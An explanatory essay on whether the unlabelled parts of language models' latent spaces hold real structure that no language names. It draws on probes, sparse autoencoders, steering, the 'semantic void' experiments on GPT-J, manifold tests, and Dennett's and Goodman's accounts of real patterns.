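# Whether the unlabelled parts of a model's latent space hold real structure that no human language has named

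## Latent spaces and how parts of them get labels

A latent space is the set of all the vectors that a given layer of a neural network could hold. A vector here is a list of numbers, and the space has one dimension per number, so a layer that works with 4,096 numbers has a latent space of 4,096 dimensions. The network turns every input, whether a sentence or a photograph, into points in each layer's latent space in turn, and computes its output from the points in the last one. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens between input and output, have labelled some parts of these spaces. For example, one direction tracks mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another tracks security flaws in computer code. The unlabelled parts may contain regularities that nobody has named, noise and by-products of training, or some of each.

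### From input to activation

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a stored vector for each one, called its embedding. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, explains that a few thousand numbers locate a word in a "word space", where "cat" is near "dog", much as longitude and latitude locate a place on the earth. Some relations between words can be expressed as arithmetic. For example, subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives a vector for Rome.

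A token's embedding does not depend on the sentence around it, so "bank" enters the model as the same vector, or list of numbers, in a text about rivers and in a text about loans. The layers then mix in information from the surrounding tokens, and after a few layers the two "banks" have different vectors. The vector that a layer holds for a token while the model processes a particular input is called an activation. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that each token has its own vector at each layer. A text of 1,000 tokens passing through 40 layers therefore produces 40,000 activations.

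### A toy latent space

A 2026 explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten uses a simplified model in which a layer holds three numbers instead of thousands. In that model, texts about cats average (0.8, 0, 0.35). The individual texts and numbers below are invented to match that average.

| Text | Activation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A kitten drinking milk | (0.9, 0.0, 0.4) | cat |
| A vet weighing a tomcat | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) | cat |
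| A bridge reopening after repairs | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | bridge |
| Cars queuing on a viaduct | (0.1, 1.0, 0.0) | bridge |
| A clause from a lease | (0.10, 0.20, 0.90) | none |
| The last step of a recipe | (0.11, 0.20, 0.90) | none |
| An aside by a chess commentator | (0.10, 0.21, 0.89) | none |

The cat texts and the bridge texts form loose clusters, and anyone who reads them can name both. The bottom three texts sit much closer together than the two cat texts do, but they have nothing obvious in common, and we can't tell why they cluster from the numbers alone. Perhaps each one makes an exception to a rule just stated, a property that English has a word for but nobody had thought to look for. Perhaps they share a property that has no word. Or perhaps all three excerpts happen to be exactly 32 tokens long, and the cluster reflects how somebody cut up the data.

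### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and that an observer can read from the model's activations, whether or not anyone has a word for it. Much of the research rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, summarises this hypothesis as the idea that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions. In the toy space, the cat direction runs from the origin through (0.8, 0, 0.35), and the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly "cat" is present. Directions can also be added together, so a text about a cat asleep on a bridge might land at (0.9, 0.9, 0.4), the sum of the cat and bridge averages. That point is far from both clusters, but both features are still easy to read from it.

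Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the general form like this:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is how strongly that direction's feature is present. For any one input, most of these strengths should be zero. This picture does not fit days of the week or months of the year. According to Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks*, they lie on circular loops in activation space, and no single straight direction captures a loop.

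*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. The toy layer's three dimensions therefore don't necessarily limit it to three features. The features' directions are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, so the features interfere with each other somewhat. Interference is easier to keep low in high dimensions, because random directions overlap less. The typical overlap (the cosine of the angle) between two random directions in d dimensions is about 1/√d, or 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096.

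The arrangement works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of the confusion that can otherwise result. Two neurons represent five concepts, so when "dog" and "heart" are both active, the combination may look like "apple". According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones can be packed together with less interference. Rare features are plausibly the ones people have had least reason to name. If this pattern holds in large models, they would also be the hardest to isolate, which would make unnamed structure difficult to find.

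### Probes

To build a linear probe, someone first picks a word, such as "cat", then collects texts that are and are not about cats, records the model's activations on them, and fits a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest version uses the average cat activation as the direction and scores a new activation by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The kitten text scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.86 and the tomcat text 0.67, while both bridge texts score about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the cat texts from the bridge texts.

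The lease clause scores 0.40, and the recipe and the chess aside score within about 0.01 of that. The probe labels all three "not cat", as it does the bridges. Its output doesn't show that the three belong together, because nobody has probed for whatever they share.

A probe also depends on the examples used to build it. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model might have separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor, and a probe built from pet stories could miss the other two. Probes are still in everyday use. For example, Anthropic built one to check whether its model Claude Mythos Preview was representing a situation as a test.

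### Neurons

A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's vector. To label it, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, picks out the excerpts where the neuron's value is highest, and looks for what they have in common.

In OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. GPT-4 then used each explanation alone to predict the neuron's activity on a text, and the explanation's score measured how well the prediction matched the real activity. Slightly over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got explanations that scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI listed several possible reasons, including that a neuron might represent many concepts at once, or a single concept that humans do not understand or have words for, but the scores alone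 do not show which is true of a given neuron.

Bricken and colleagues describe two mixed neurons. One, in the vision model Inception v1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The other, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition is one explanation, but they also worked out that a neuron can become mixed without it. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the prediction is certain a quarter of the time and spread over three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the prediction is always spread over two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

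### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops the assumption that the meaningful units are the neurons. It is a second network, which learns a large list of directions and rewrites each activation of the original model as a sum of a few of them. Each entry in the list is a latent. (Anthropic's papers call the entries "features", which blurs the difference between an item in a learned list and the property that it may or may not track.) The version that Templeton and colleagues used has three parts, here with slightly simpler symbols:

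fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

In the top line, the strength of latent i is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, with ReLU turning any negative result into zero. The middle line rebuilds the activation from the latents' directions, giving the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions to make L small.

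L has two terms. The first, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so it grows when the SAE loses information. The second, the sum after λ, adds up the strengths of all active latents, each multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖. It grows when the SAE uses many latents or uses them strongly. Without ‖dᵢ‖, training could shrink the penalty almost to zero by making every strength tiny and every direction long, without using fewer latents. The number λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Lowering λ gives a more accurate reconstruction made of more latents, which people find harder to interpret, as Shu and colleagues explain.

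Neither term depends on words. Training an SAE on the toy layer could well yield a latent for the unlabelled cluster, because using one direction to rebuild all three activations helps keep L low. But a low L does not guarantee that the latents match anything the model represents. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, treat recovery of the underlying structure as something to test separately.

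Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. They preferred SAEs, a fairly weak method, partly because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot access. Templeton and colleagues trained larger SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. No latent's label covers the residue, which is the part of the activations that a reconstruction misses.

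Researchers now dispute whether interpretability needs this second network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE latents. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further. In an essay that thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in large current models each have one central concept. thezvi considers this an important update but thinks some of the excitement about it was excessive.

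### Labelling latents by machine

Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that does it for about $200 per million latents. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and its SAE and recorded where each latent was active. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70b Instruct, then wrote a description of each latent from 40 excerpts where it was active, each 32 tokens long. One latent was active on phrases such as "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression", and the explainer described it as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

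Another model, the scorer, then receives the description and a mix of excerpts, and must pick out those on which the latent is active. Paulo and colleagues call this detection. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the scorer must determine whether the right tokens are marked. A description that names the right tokens but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both.

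Descriptions written from only the most strongly active excerpts tend to be clear but too narrow, while excerpts drawn evenly from every level of activity can produce descriptions too broad to mean much. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a description as a hypothesis. They consider a label weak evidence if it rests only on selected active examples, and they ask for tests on near misses, which would reveal a wrong label.

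The Golden Gate Bridge latent is an example of a well-labelled latent. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 excerpts that activated the latent. The excerpts that activated it most strongly were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker activations included similar bridges and other monuments. They had more trouble measuring how reliably the latent is active when a text mentions the bridge.

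### Steering

The remaining way to get a label is to change the activation and watch what the model writes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs:

x′ = x + α·d

with α setting the strength. When the direction comes from an SAE, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the latent, as here, and leaving the residue in place. Substituting the whole reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the damage from whatever the SAE failed to copy.

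In May 2024 Anthropic let the public try a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge latent turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In that case the latent already had a label, and steering confirmed it. Steering can also suggest a label for a latent that lacks one. Paulo and colleagues found a latent with no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it, but turning it up made the model produce words related to reputation. Someone who looked only at the inputs might have concluded that the latent could not be named.

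### Three separate questions

Researchers train a probe to detect a concept they have already named, so it can find only that concept. When they study neurons and latents, they find a pattern first and then look for words to describe it. Steering can use a direction found either way. A failed probe for "cat" is therefore evidence only about how the model represents cats, while a latent that nobody can describe well is at least a candidate for unnamed structure.

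Suppose an SAE produces a latent for the lease, the recipe and the chess aside, and the explainer's description of it scores badly. The latent is then only a candidate for real structure that no language has named. Whether the structure is real depends on whether new texts fall in the same place, and whether they would also do so in a comparison case, such as a network with random weights. Researchers can check this without having a word for the structure. Lawyers or chess players may already have a term for it, so finding out whether it has been named means asking people as well as examining the network. Even if no term exists, a person might learn from enough examples to pick out the same texts, and could then coin one. The explainer's bad score is therefore weak evidence that no word exists, weaker evidence that none could, and hardly any evidence about whether the cluster is real.

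## Empty volume, visited regions and directions

In the toy latent space, the lease clause, the recipe step and the chess aside fall close together near (0.10, 0.20, 0.90). This is an unlabelled visited region, meaning that activations fall there but nobody has a label for it. The area around (5, −7, 3) has no label either, but it is empty volume, meaning space that no ordinary input reaches. People use "unnamed region" for both cases, though they require different evidence.

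"Unnamed region" can also refer to an unlabelled direction, which is not a place. The cat direction passes through the cat cluster and continues into empty volume, and it also leads from the bridge cluster to texts about cats on bridges. One direction can therefore cross many regions, and labelling it doesn't identify what else those regions contain.

### How much of the space is empty

The open language model GPT-J, released in 2021, stores 50,257 token embeddings of 4,096 numbers each. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64 here, so about 95% of random pairs meet at an angle between 88.2° and 91.8°. Among the roughly 5 billion pairs formed by 100,000 random directions, on average fewer than one would be more than 6° from a right angle.

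This near-orthogonality means that any one vector has very little space around it, in terms of angle. The share of all directions that lie within an angle θ of a given vector is roughly

sin(θ)^(d−1) / (cos θ · √(2πd))

when the number of dimensions d is large. On a circle, a third of all directions lie within 60° of a given one, and on an ordinary sphere a quarter do. In 100 dimensions the share is about one in 20 million. In 4,096 dimensions the numerator is 0.866 to the power 4,095, or about 10^−255.8, and the denominator is about 80, so the share is about 10^−258. Multiplying by 50,257 gives about 10^−253 for all of GPT-J's tokens together, even if none of their neighbourhoods overlapped.

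Sixty degrees is a generous definition of "near", since a cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from the average for a random pair. Even if someone labelled a trillion activations in a layer of this size, less than 10^−245 of the space would be within 60° of one. The unlabelled share of a latent space is nearly 100% however many activations people label, so it doesn't measure how much they have failed to name. Almost every string of 100 letters is gibberish too, and that isn't evidence that English has many undiscovered words.

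*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) uses a stricter definition that needs no angle. A model has a limited set of prompts, and each prompt produces one activation per token at a given layer. The activations that prompts can reach are therefore separate points, and the paper calls everything else "holes". Under assumptions about how training starts, it proves that steering lands in a hole with probability 1, whether the steering vector is random or, as is usual, the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts. Even a vector chosen to land exactly on another prompt's activation matches it for only one token, after which the two sequences diverge.

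By this definition, though, an activation shifted by a billionth is also in a hole. The proof doesn't distinguish a point very close to a thousand real activations from a point far from all of them. A useful definition of a visited region has to include some space around the activations, and how much is partly a choice.

### The "semantic void" experiments

The best-known attempt to find out what is in the empty volume is a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. In *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) moved the embedding of a real token, " hatred", further and further in one direction and had GPT-J define the result each time. The definition stayed sensible for a while, then became circular, and finally described a person who is not a member of some group. Other tokens and directions led to similar endings.

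He then computed the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings, and picked 100 random points at each of 112 distances from it, ranging from 0.018 to about 22,000. Nearly all real tokens lie at a distance of about 1. He put each point into the model in place of a token's embedding, inside a prompt that began "A typical definition of", and recorded how GPT-J completed the sentence.

| Distance from the centroid | Common themes in the definitions |
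|---|---|
| 0 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.5 | A person who is a member of a group |
| About 1, where the real tokens are | Group membership, authority, states of being, the ability to do something |
| Just beyond 1 | Religious groups, royalty, exclusion, holes, and soon animals |
| About 2 to 200 | Small, round, flat or pointed things; metal, wood, stone and cloth |
| Beyond 500 | A person in a group with some common characteristic |

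The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the zone where the tokens are. mwatkins noticed that they rarely mentioned modern technology and thought they might reflect a crude ontology, arranged in layers around the centroid. He didn't claim to know what it meant and asked readers for suggestions.

In the follow-up, *Mapping the semantic void II*, mwatkins (2024) moved along straight lines from the centroid through ten real tokens. At the embedding for " broccoli", GPT-J gave a reasonable definition, a vegetable with a green head and a stalk. Farther out, it kept describing a vegetable or plant up to a distance of about 145, then switched to group membership. In the other direction, towards the centroid, the definition became a member of the British Royal Family at a distance of about 0.52, and then the usual person in a group.

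He also tried the lines between all 45 pairs of the ten tokens, where unnamed concepts might lie. In most cases the definition changed from one token's to the other's about halfway along, sometimes with something generic in between. Between the radio and the laundry, the generic definition was a place where people buy or sell things. A few lines produced blends, including a trumpet used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia on the line from " Laos" to " trumpet".

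Later he drew 1,000 random points from the region where the real tokens lie. Group membership accounted for 63% of the definitions, and four generic themes for 94%. Definitions as specific as that of broccoli almost never appeared. In April 2024 he extended the experiment to fifteen other open models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMa and Mistral, and found many of the same themes. Eight of the sixteen models gave the same word-for-word definition of a person outside the Mormon church.

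### The shells

mwatkins first described the tokens as lying where two thin shells intersect, one centred on the origin with a radius of about 2 and the other on the centroid with a radius of about 1. In the comments, leogao showed that random numbers do the same. He drew 10,000 points from a Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions and shifted them all by 3 in every coordinate. Their distances from the origin bunched tightly around 100, and their distances from their own centre around a much smaller value, which works out at √1000, or about 32.

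This is an example of concentration of measure. The squared distance is a sum of 1,000 terms, and with so many terms, the high and low ones largely cancel out. For a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the distance from the centre is 64, give or take about 0.7. Distances from any other reference point also cluster around a single value, so the same cloud lies in a "shell" around every point.

mwatkins's measurements of GPT-J fit a single cloud very well. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin, and the tokens are on average 1.003 from the centroid. If those two displacements are at right angles, the tokens should be √(1.718² + 1.003²) = 1.99 from the origin, and he measured about 2. Two tokens should be √2 × 1.003 = 1.418 apart, and he measured an average of 1.419 over 10 million pairs. He accepted the objection and added a note to the post.

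The centroid's distance of 1.718 from the origin needs further explanation. Dmitry Vaintrob, another commenter, pointed out that the average of many random vectors should be close to zero, and wondered whether the tokens share a component that marks the presence of a concept. Another reader suggested that the centroid leans towards meanings for which a language has many nearly interchangeable words. Either would be a real regularity in the tokens, but not in the empty volume around them.

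Random sampling was also unlikely to find much because of the geometry. If the tokens point in random directions from their centroid, the one closest in angle to a new random point is still typically about 86° away. Jan Kulveit guessed that the definitions were richest at distances of 5 to 10 because concepts that take several tokens, such as "spotted salamander", usually have embeddings of about that size. He may be right about the sizes, but a random point at distance 5 would still be at almost a right angle to the embedding of "spotted salamander".

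### Layer normalisation and the empty string

Several readers thought mwatkins had neglected layer normalisation. Before a layer of GPT-J processes a vector, this step subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and rescales the result to a standard size. The first layer therefore gets the same input from a vector and from a copy ten times as long. Distance from the centroid still matters because it affects a vector's direction from the origin. All points within 0.1 of the centroid lie within about 3° of the centroid's direction, so they look nearly identical after normalisation. That may be why they all got nearly the same definition.

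It would also explain why the layers disappeared in the original post when mwatkins measured distance from the origin, and why points only 0.05 away already gave a wide range of definitions. These points lie in every direction from the origin, and normalisation scales them up.

In the comments on the second post, jacob_drori proposed a mechanism for the very long vectors. He suggested that GPT-J might define a word in three steps:

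1. An early part of the network adds a marker to the quoted word's vector, to the effect that this is the word to define.
2. A later part searches the prompt for the marker.
3. It copies the information it finds there to the end of the prompt, where the definition begins.

A marker of length 1 stays readable after normalisation when the embedding has length 2, because it is a sizeable part of the total. When the embedding has length 1,000, normalisation shrinks the marker to almost nothing. The search then fails, and the model completes the sentence without any information about the word. jacob_drori said that he hadn't tested this and that the details might be wrong.

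mwatkins called it the best explanation he had seen, but then found a result that made him doubt it. He gave GPT-J the same kind of prompt with nothing at all between the quotation marks. No artificial vector was involved, and the model still wrote "A person who is a member of a group." Somebody with access to the base version of GPT-4 told him that it did the same.

GPT-J produces one of these definitions even when the prompt contains only an empty pair of quotation marks where the word should be, so a strangely sized vector isn't necessary to get them. This makes it less likely that the definitions describe the empty volume, because the model produced one without being given a point to describe. The simplest reading is that GPT-J completes a dictionary entry this way when it has no usable information about the word, either because the vector is too long or because the quotation marks are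 empty.

Glitch tokens may be a third. These are strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" that have their own token but hardly ever appeared in training, so their embeddings had probably moved little from their random starting values. According to mwatkins, GPT-3 defined that one as a person who is not a member of the dominant culture, and defined several others similarly. He took this as a sign that GPT-3 had the same layered ontology. One would also expect such definitions from a model that had learned almost nothing about these tokens.

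The definitions also depend on the prompt's wording. When mwatkins began the prompt with "According to the dictionary" instead, about 90% of the definitions at a distance of 0.1 were "to be" or "to become", and the theme of group membership disappeared. Further out, the two prompts gave more similar results. The theme therefore seems to come from the sentence around the gap, at least near the centroid.

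The definitions are probably so oddly specific partly because the text was generated at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. If each token in a ten-token phrase has a 60% chance of following the ones before it, the whole phrase has a probability of only 0.6%, but the model will produce it every time. Once a definition reaches "a member of the Church of", it has few common continuations, two of which are the Latter-day Saints and England. Nobody has explained in detail why small round objects come up so often at intermediate distances.

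### What agreement between the models shows

How strong the evidence from sixteen models' similar answers is depends on what the answers agree about. Each model has its own coordinates, so no point in Mistral's latent space corresponds to a given point in GPT-J's, and the experiments sampled the points at random. The agreement therefore can't be about what is at a particular place. It could be about what is at a particular distance from the centroid, but the definition about the Mormon church appeared at a distance of 10 in GPT-J, 50 in the largest Pythia model, and anywhere from 0.5 to 2,500 in GPT-2 XL.

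The models share a lot of training text. GPT-J and the Pythia models were trained on the same collection, the Pile, and the others on overlapping parts of the web. Dictionary entries for nouns mostly start by naming a broad class, and "a person who" is a very common opening. Models trained on the same kind of text will produce similar sentences when the word itself provides no useful information. One reader tried the empty quotation marks on cosmo-1b, a model trained mostly on synthetic text, and got "the set of all functions from X to Y". This is only one completion from one model, but it suggests that the default completion depends on the training text.

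A fairer test would hold the architecture fixed, change the training text, and compare the definitions from random points with those from an empty slot. If the two changed together, the empty volume would have contributed little. If the definitions from random points still agreed across models with unrelated training text, and those from empty slots didn't, that agreement would need an explanation.

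### Why every point produces a word

The last step of a language model turns a vector h into a probability for every token t:

p(t | h) = exp(w_t·h + b_t) / Σ_s exp(w_s·h + b_s)

Here w_t is a stored vector for token t, b_t is a constant, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets some probability at every h, and the probabilities add up to 1. This is true even at an h that no text produces, and the formula has no separate outcome to mark such a point.

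*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) describes this geometrically. If the model always picks the most likely token, the formula divides the space into one region per token, with no gaps. When all the stored vectors have the same length and the constants are zero, each point belongs to the token whose vector is nearest. This holds for empty volume as well as visited regions.

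The toy latent space shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "cat" and "bridge", whose stored vectors are the cat average (0.8, 0, 0.35) and the bridge average (0.1, 0.9, 0.05). The kitten text at (0.9, 0, 0.4) scores 0.86 for "cat" and 0.11 for "bridge", which gives "cat" a probability of 68%. The point (5, −7, 3) scores 5.05 and −5.65, which gives "cat" a probability of 99.998%, even though no text reaches that point. In a real model, normalisation before the last step would remove the effect of the vector's greater length, but the model would still assign the point a word.

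In the semantic void experiments, the fluency of the definitions comes largely from the rest of the prompt. Only one vector was artificial, the ordinary tokens around it set up a dictionary entry, and GPT-J generated each new word from the words before it. A fluent definition therefore shows that GPT-J can write definitions, but is no evidence of content at the artificial point. Evidence of such content would have to show that the output depends on the point in some regular way that an empty slot or a null model doesn't reproduce.

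Points between tokens are not necessarily unnamed concepts either. Mabrok measured the logit gap between the most likely token and the runner-up in six small models. At roughly 40% to 51% of positions the gap was under 0.5, which means the top token was less than 1.65 times as likely as the runner-up. He interprets this as a sign that a vocabulary is too coarse for the continuous meanings inside the model, which may be true in some cases. But a near tie between "sofa" and "couch" doesn't require a third concept between them, because the text could continue with either word.

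Output from empty volume can also be bad. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that steering sometimes fails because it pushes activations into regions that later layers never received as input in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes something similar in its model, in which reliability falls as steering gets stronger. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) provides some direct evidence. Its experiments steered a model between groups of activations, both in a straight line and along the curve on which the real activations lay. The model's predictions were far from the intended ones with the straight line and much closer with the curve.

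### The shape of the visited region

A straight line between two visited points can leave the visited region because that region is thin and often curved. For example, mwatkins's line from " radio" to " laundry" left it. The ends of the line were a little over 1 from the centroid, but the midpoint was at 0.75, outside the zone that holds almost all tokens. If the displacements from the centroid to the two ends were at right angles, the midpoint would be at 0.74.

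Many researchers assume that the visited region is a manifold, a shape that looks flat up close and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. The surface of the earth is a two-dimensional manifold inside three-dimensional space. Under the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near such a shape, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If this holds for activations, a few coordinates would be enough to locate any activation, whether or not those coordinates had names.

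In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested that hypothesis on the token embeddings of four models. They counted how many other tokens fell inside a ball around each token as the ball grew. Doubling the radius gives four times as many points on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid, so the rate of growth shows the local dimension. On a manifold without sharp bends, that rate should not change suddenly.

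In GPT-2 it changed significantly at 68 of 50,257 tokens, and in the other three models at 33 to 54. Those are small fractions, but a manifold should have no such points. The dimension also varied widely from place to place. In GPT-2, small-scale dimensions ranged from 20 to 531 across the middle half of the tokens.

Some of the irregular tokens have several meanings, and others are fragments of words. Robinson and colleagues think the irregularities may come from language or from training. Two of the models, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B, have identical lists of tokens but different irregularities, so at least some of the pattern depends on the training run. A visited region can therefore have an irregularity unrelated to the meaning of the text. In the test, very sharp curvature can also look the same as a break in the shape.

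It also covers only the embedding table, where "visited" has an unusually simple meaning. GPT-J's embedding layer can produce only 50,257 vectors, so every artificial point in the semantic void experiments was in empty volume by construction. In later layers, the activation for "bank" depends on the surrounding text, so the visited region can be much richer.

Mabrok looked at those later layers in the same six models, which have up to 1.5 billion parameters. He estimated the number of dimensions from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. The estimate rose in the middle layers to a peak of 19 to 22 dimensions, then fell. The full spaces have 768 to 2,048 dimensions. If the estimate is right, a random step away from an activation in the largest of these spaces would have about 1% of its squared length along the directions of the visited region.

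Mabrok's exact figure may be too low, because he had only about 1,800 activations per layer, and estimates of this kind tend to come out too low when the sample is small and the true dimension is high. A low dimension also doesn't show that the shape is smooth. Mabrok's results don't settle whether later layers form a manifold. They also don't contradict the results of Robinson and colleagues, who tested a different layer for a different property.

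Two methods from 2026 describe the visited region without assuming that it is one smooth shape. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides it into many local regions and gives each a centre and a few directions of its own:

x ≈ μ_k + W_k·z

Here μ_k is the centre of region k, the columns of W_k are the directions along which activations in that region vary, and z is how far an activation lies along each direction. In the toy space, one region would be centred on the cat average, and one of its directions would run from the tomcat text to the kitten text. Each region has its own list of directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder has one list for the whole space. *Through the LENS* (2026), which extends the method to models that process images as well as text, reports that earlier work had used such regions to locate concepts and to steer language models.

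*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on activations. The model learns which activations are typical, and researchers can use it to keep steered activations close to typical ones. Neither method needs labels, so both can include the lease, recipe and chess cluster in their description if enough texts fall there.

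### Unlabelled directions

Unlabelled directions are easy to find, since any list of 4,096 random numbers defines one in a 4,096-dimensional latent space. Some activations will always rank highest along it, and some tokens will always lie closest to it. In GPT-2 Large, the ten tokens closest in angle to a random vector usually look unrelated, but by one informal estimate they share something recognisable about a fifth of the time. In one case, many were present-tense verbs. A theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction.

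An unlabelled direction is interesting if real activations vary along it in a pattern. For example, legal exceptions might have consistently higher values along it than legal rules, in texts that nobody used to find the direction. Such a pattern concerns visited regions, so the direction's behaviour in empty volume is not evidence for or against it. Steering too far along the direction can, however, push an activation into empty volume.

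For now, the question therefore concerns visited regions and the directions along which activations vary inside them. Empty volume can become visited if a model receives new kinds of input or further training, and the question would then apply there too. Until then there is little to investigate, because new texts can test whether the lease cluster holds up but there are none to collect for a point like (5, −7, 3).

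## What makes a structure real

Nobody has a name for what the lease clause, the recipe step and the chess aside have in common, if anything. A definition of "real structure" can't require a name, because that would rule out unnamed structure by definition. Most of the definition can be built from the work of two philosophers. Daniel Dennett tied the reality of a pattern to how much it shortens a description of the data. Nelson Goodman showed that a regularity can fit every past case and still be a bad guide to the next one.

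### Patterns as shorter descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern in data is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the "bit map", which lists every data point in turn. The pattern is real "whether or not anyone can concoct" that description.

His example is a set of six frames, each with 900 black or white dots. One program printed them all in rows of ninety, alternating ten black dots with ten white, which produces five black bars. It also added random noise, ranging from very little to enough to hide the bars completely. A bit map of any frame takes 900 bits. For a nearly clean frame, stating the rule and listing a few exceptions takes far fewer. In the noisiest frame, listing the exceptions takes up all the bits that the rule saves.

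The best description can be much shorter than the obvious one. Suppose the noise flips a quarter of the dots. Giving the position of one exception takes about 10 bits, so 225 exceptions would take 2,250, two and a half times the length of the bit map. But a good code needs on average only 900 × H(p) bits, where p is the share of flipped dots and

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

That comes to about 730 bits when p is 0.25, 73 when it is 0.01, and the full 900 when it is 0.5. Stating the rule for the bars adds a little to each total. At 25% noise the bars are therefore real by Dennett's criterion, even for someone who only knows how to list positions.

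People see the bars immediately because human vision is good at finding edges. If someone wrote the same dots as hexadecimal digits, hardly anyone would notice a pattern. Dennett concludes that creatures with other senses or interests might easily perceive patterns that humans can't, and that those patterns would have been there all along.

The unlabelled cluster in the toy space also passes the test. Its nine numbers take about 60 bits to write to two decimal places. Giving the centre, (0.10, 0.20, 0.90), and each number's distance from it, which is never more than 0.01, takes about 34 bits. Describing this scheme also takes bits, which could cancel the saving for three texts but not for three thousand.

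Dennett allows for several real patterns in the same data. In his example, Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates a lot of noise, while Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise. Both get rich by betting on the next data point. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them is right. Similarly, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations could produce different lists of latents that both describe real structure.

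The Bactra Review's piece on Dennett's essay collection *Brainchildren* points out that the criterion applies to one fixed set of data. Interpretability researchers also need to know whether a pattern will continue beyond the activations they happened to record. According to the philosopher James W. McAllister, Dennett relied on this second test, projectability, as well as on economy of description.

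### Grue

Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds after t. Goodman called a property projectible if its past cases support predictions about new ones, and he asked why "green" qualifies and "grue" doesn't.

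The toy cluster has a milder version of this problem. The descriptions "makes an exception to a rule just stated" and "comes from an excerpt exactly 32 tokens long" are both short, and both may fit all three texts. Their predictions differ for excerpts of 64 tokens, so we can test them with new data, whereas we can't use more emeralds to test green against grue until t has passed.

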